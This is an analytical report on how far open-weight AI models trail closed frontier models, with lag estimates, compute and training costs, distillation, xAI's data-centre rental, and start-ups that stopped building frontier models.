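Researchers usually measure how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones by finding when a closed model first reached the best open-weight model's current score. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists several such comparisons. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, estimated the lag for V4-Pro. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 tests. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports an estimate by Britain's AI Security Institute.

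| Source | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General capability | 3 months |
| *DeepSeek-V4*, 2026 | V4-Pro on reasoning tests | 3 to 6 months |
| CAISI, April 2026 | V4-Pro on a range of tests | 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability | 4 months |
| Semafor, August 2026 | Cyber capability | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber capability | 6 to 7 months |
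| *How far behind are open models?* | Public tests | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private tests | 8 to 10 months |

In the newest measurement, from October 2026, the best open-weight model was 6 to 7 months behind in cyber capability. The lag in general capability was four months when last measured, in May. The longer lag on private tests suggests that open models do better on tests their developers can see and prepare for. The lag is therefore probably longer than four months for work that doesn't resemble the public tests.

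Chinese developers may have narrowed the gap since then. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored within three points of the best American model on an index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, according to an October article in a Korean newspaper (박, 2026, *중국 AI, 미국 턱밑 추격…문샷AI·딥시크 'AA 평가' 최상위권*).

The lag of open-weight models behind closed ones also depends on which companies choose to publish their models. Mark Zuckerberg argued for open models in 2024, but Meta later moved towards closed ones. The Chinese company Baidu moved from closed models to open ones after DeepSeek's success. If the strongest open-weight developer stopped publishing, the measured lag would grow even if no developer had become worse at training models.

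### How followers stay close with less computing

In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Developers that follow later need less computation, but this makes up for only a small part of the gap. The computation needed for a given result halves about every eight months, so a developer that reaches the same result four to eight months later needs 1.4 to 2 times less. To make up for a tenfold gap, it must find another five- to sevenfold saving.

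A shortage of chips can encourage efficiency. A developer with few chips has good reason to try risky designs, while one with a huge training run has more to lose if a new design fails. But a shortage also limits experiments and can slow a developer down, as DeepSeek's trouble with V4 shows. Rich developers can also adopt the efficient designs, especially when their inventors publish them.

Talent is unlikely to explain the saving either. DeepSeek's researchers are very good, but richer companies can hire equally good people and pay them more. Epoch AI estimates that junior researchers earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. ChinaTalk reports that DeepSeek lost both staff and its lead over Chinese competitors.

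Published work gives followers more help. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several developers produced their own within months. OpenAI had revealed little about its method, but other developers now knew that the approach worked. Epoch AI estimates that training one of these later models, DeepSeek's R1, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and guesses that o1 took ten times as much. However, leading developers also learn from followers, and MiniMax and Z.ai still spent most of their research compute on work other than final training runs.

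Training on a stronger model's outputs probably helps followers the most, because the leader gains much less from training on theirs. DeepSeek used R1's answers to train smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen family. The 32-billion-parameter version answered 62% of a set of difficult science questions correctly, compared with 72% for R1. The 1.5-billion-parameter version answered only 34% correctly, so the amount a small model can learn this way is limited.

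Epoch AI thinks this method can reduce the computation needed several-fold across a broad range of skills, but probably not tenfold. Followers also have to do their own reinforcement learning. How much Chinese developers owe to American models is disputed. The House Homeland Security Committee says federal investigations found that major Chinese developers used fraudulent accounts to collect outputs on a large scale. The committee's report is a political document that argues for tougher rules, and Anthropic, which has made similar accusations, competes with the companies it accuses.

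### xAI's spare data centre

xAI's Colossus 1 and 2 data centres in Memphis had about 550,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026, in a deal that valued it at $250 billion. In May, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year, Epoch AI reports. Amodei said at the time that Anthropic had planned for tenfold growth in 2026 but was growing at a pace that could reach eightyfold.

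Colossus 1 has the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s. If the whole payment were for that site, Anthropic would be paying $5.70 per H100-equivalent-hour, more than twice the March price of a one-year contract. The real rate must be lower because the payment also covers part of Colossus 2, but Epoch AI thinks it may still include a large premium. The rental may therefore be good business for SpaceX, even though it strengthens a competitor.

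xAI wasn't short of hardware by most standards, but Grok 4's record training run didn't give it a clear lead over its rivals. Epoch AI considers Grok 3 and Grok 4 probably inefficient for their size.

One possible reason is that xAI used its chips inefficiently. Parekh cites a report that training at Colossus 1 achieved only 11% of the chips' peak speed, compared with more than 40% at other developers. At those rates, 300,000 chips would do as much useful work as about 82,500 at a competitor. The figure doesn't necessarily indicate spare capacity, as Parekh takes it to, because chips can be in use all day and still achieve 11% if they spend most of their time waiting for data.

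Owning chips doesn't guarantee a leading model, but a shortage of them may have been part of xAI's problem, since it had only about half as much computing power as Anthropic at the end of 2025. xAI has not dropped out, and it planned to expand Colossus 2 to 1.4 million H100-equivalents, more than it had in both data centres before the rental.

### Start-ups that stopped and developers that continue

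Inflection AI, an American start-up, raised $1.3 billion in June 2023 and planned a cluster of 22,000 H100s. Nine months later Microsoft hired two of Inflection's founders and most of its staff, and reportedly paid about $650 million, mainly to license its models. Inflection turned to AI tools for businesses. Its new chief executive, Sean White, told TechCrunch in November 2024 that the company was no longer competing to build the next generation of models.

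Character.AI, which offers chatbots that play characters, made a similar change. In August 2024 Google rehired Character.AI's founders and reportedly paid $2.7 billion in a deal that included a licence to the start-up's technology. Dominic Perella, the interim chief executive of Character.AI, told the Financial Times that training frontier models had become too expensive even for a start-up with a very large budget. The company decided to rely more on other developers' models and concentrate on its consumer product.

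The German developer Aleph Alpha announced more than $500 million of funding in 2023, although only part of it was equity. In 2024 it shifted its focus to software that helps companies and governments use AI, including models from other developers. Its founder, Jonas Andrulis, told Bloomberg that having a European language model was not enough of a business to justify the investment.

In each case, the company had high costs and too little revenue to cover them. A company also has reason to blame the cost of training rather than admit that its models or products had fallen behind. Investors didn't necessarily lose everything, since large companies paid a lot for the staff and technology.

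Mistral shows that a European company can keep developing AI models with much less money than the leading developers. It raised €1.7 billion in September 2025, including €1.3 billion from ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-manufacturing machines. Three months later it released Mistral Large 3, an open-weight model trained on 3,000 Nvidia chips. Mistral also sells AI services run under European control, so its business doesn't depend entirely on having the best model.

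Public institutions have also continued to develop models, with different aims. Two Swiss federal universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus in 2025 with open weights, data and training code. The larger version has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, including text in more than 1,000 languages. Training it took about twice as much computation as DeepSeek-V3, because it uses all of its parameters for every token, but it was less capable. Its developers wanted a model that outsiders could inspect and reproduce, which isn't possible with V3.

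### The price of leading, following and adapting

The cost depends heavily on how close to the frontier a developer wants to be.

| Aim | Example | What the figure covers | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead | OpenAI, 2025 | A year of research compute | about $9 billion |
| Follow some months behind | MiniMax and Z.ai | A year of research compute for each | $141 million and $216 million |
| Train an open model for other aims | Apertus, 70 billion parameters | Main training stage at V3's cost per operation | about $10 million |
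| Adapt an existing model | A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on R1's answers | Chip time for one run | about $1,700 |

The last row assumes 4 billion tokens of R1's answers, which Epoch AI thinks is enough, and H100s running at 35% of peak speed for $2.74 an hour each. It excludes the cost of generating those answers. A developer would also need several attempts, but even a hundred would cost about $170,000. A university or a small company can therefore afford to adapt a good model that someone else has published.

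Access to Chinese models may become more restricted. The House Homeland Security Committee reports that new Chinese licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has reportedly considered limiting foreign access to its most advanced models.

Following the leading developers is also becoming more expensive. If the cost of leading rises 3.5-fold a year, the costs of a follower that stays the same number of months behind will tend to rise at a similar rate. A follower that spent $200 million in one year would need about $2.5 billion two years later, unless it found new ways to cut costs. This is probably one reason DeepSeek began to raise money.

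### Survivors and self-reported costs

Companies that failed early or never started are easier to overlook than those that kept up. Suppose 20 companies each spend $200 million trying to follow the leaders and two succeed. Each survivor caught up for $200 million, but investors as a group spent $2 billion per success. An investor who looked only at the survivors would greatly underestimate the risk.

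Companies also choose which costs to report. DeepSeek listed what it had excluded, but much of the press coverage repeated the total without mentioning the exclusions. Subsidised computing can make a developer's reported spending lower than what a competitor would pay for the same work. Performance claims need similar caution. DeepSeek estimated that V4-Pro was 3 to 6 months behind the frontier, while CAISI estimated 8 months. CAISI is an American agency and may be biased, but the lag on private tests is closer to its estimate.

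A fairer study would start with every company that had raised at least $100 million by the end of 2023 to train general-purpose models, and follow them all, whatever the outcome. It would count abandoned training runs and later sales of staff and technology, and compare every model on tests its developer hadn't seen. Researchers could then estimate how often a given budget is enough to keep up, which they can't do from a handful of famous cases.
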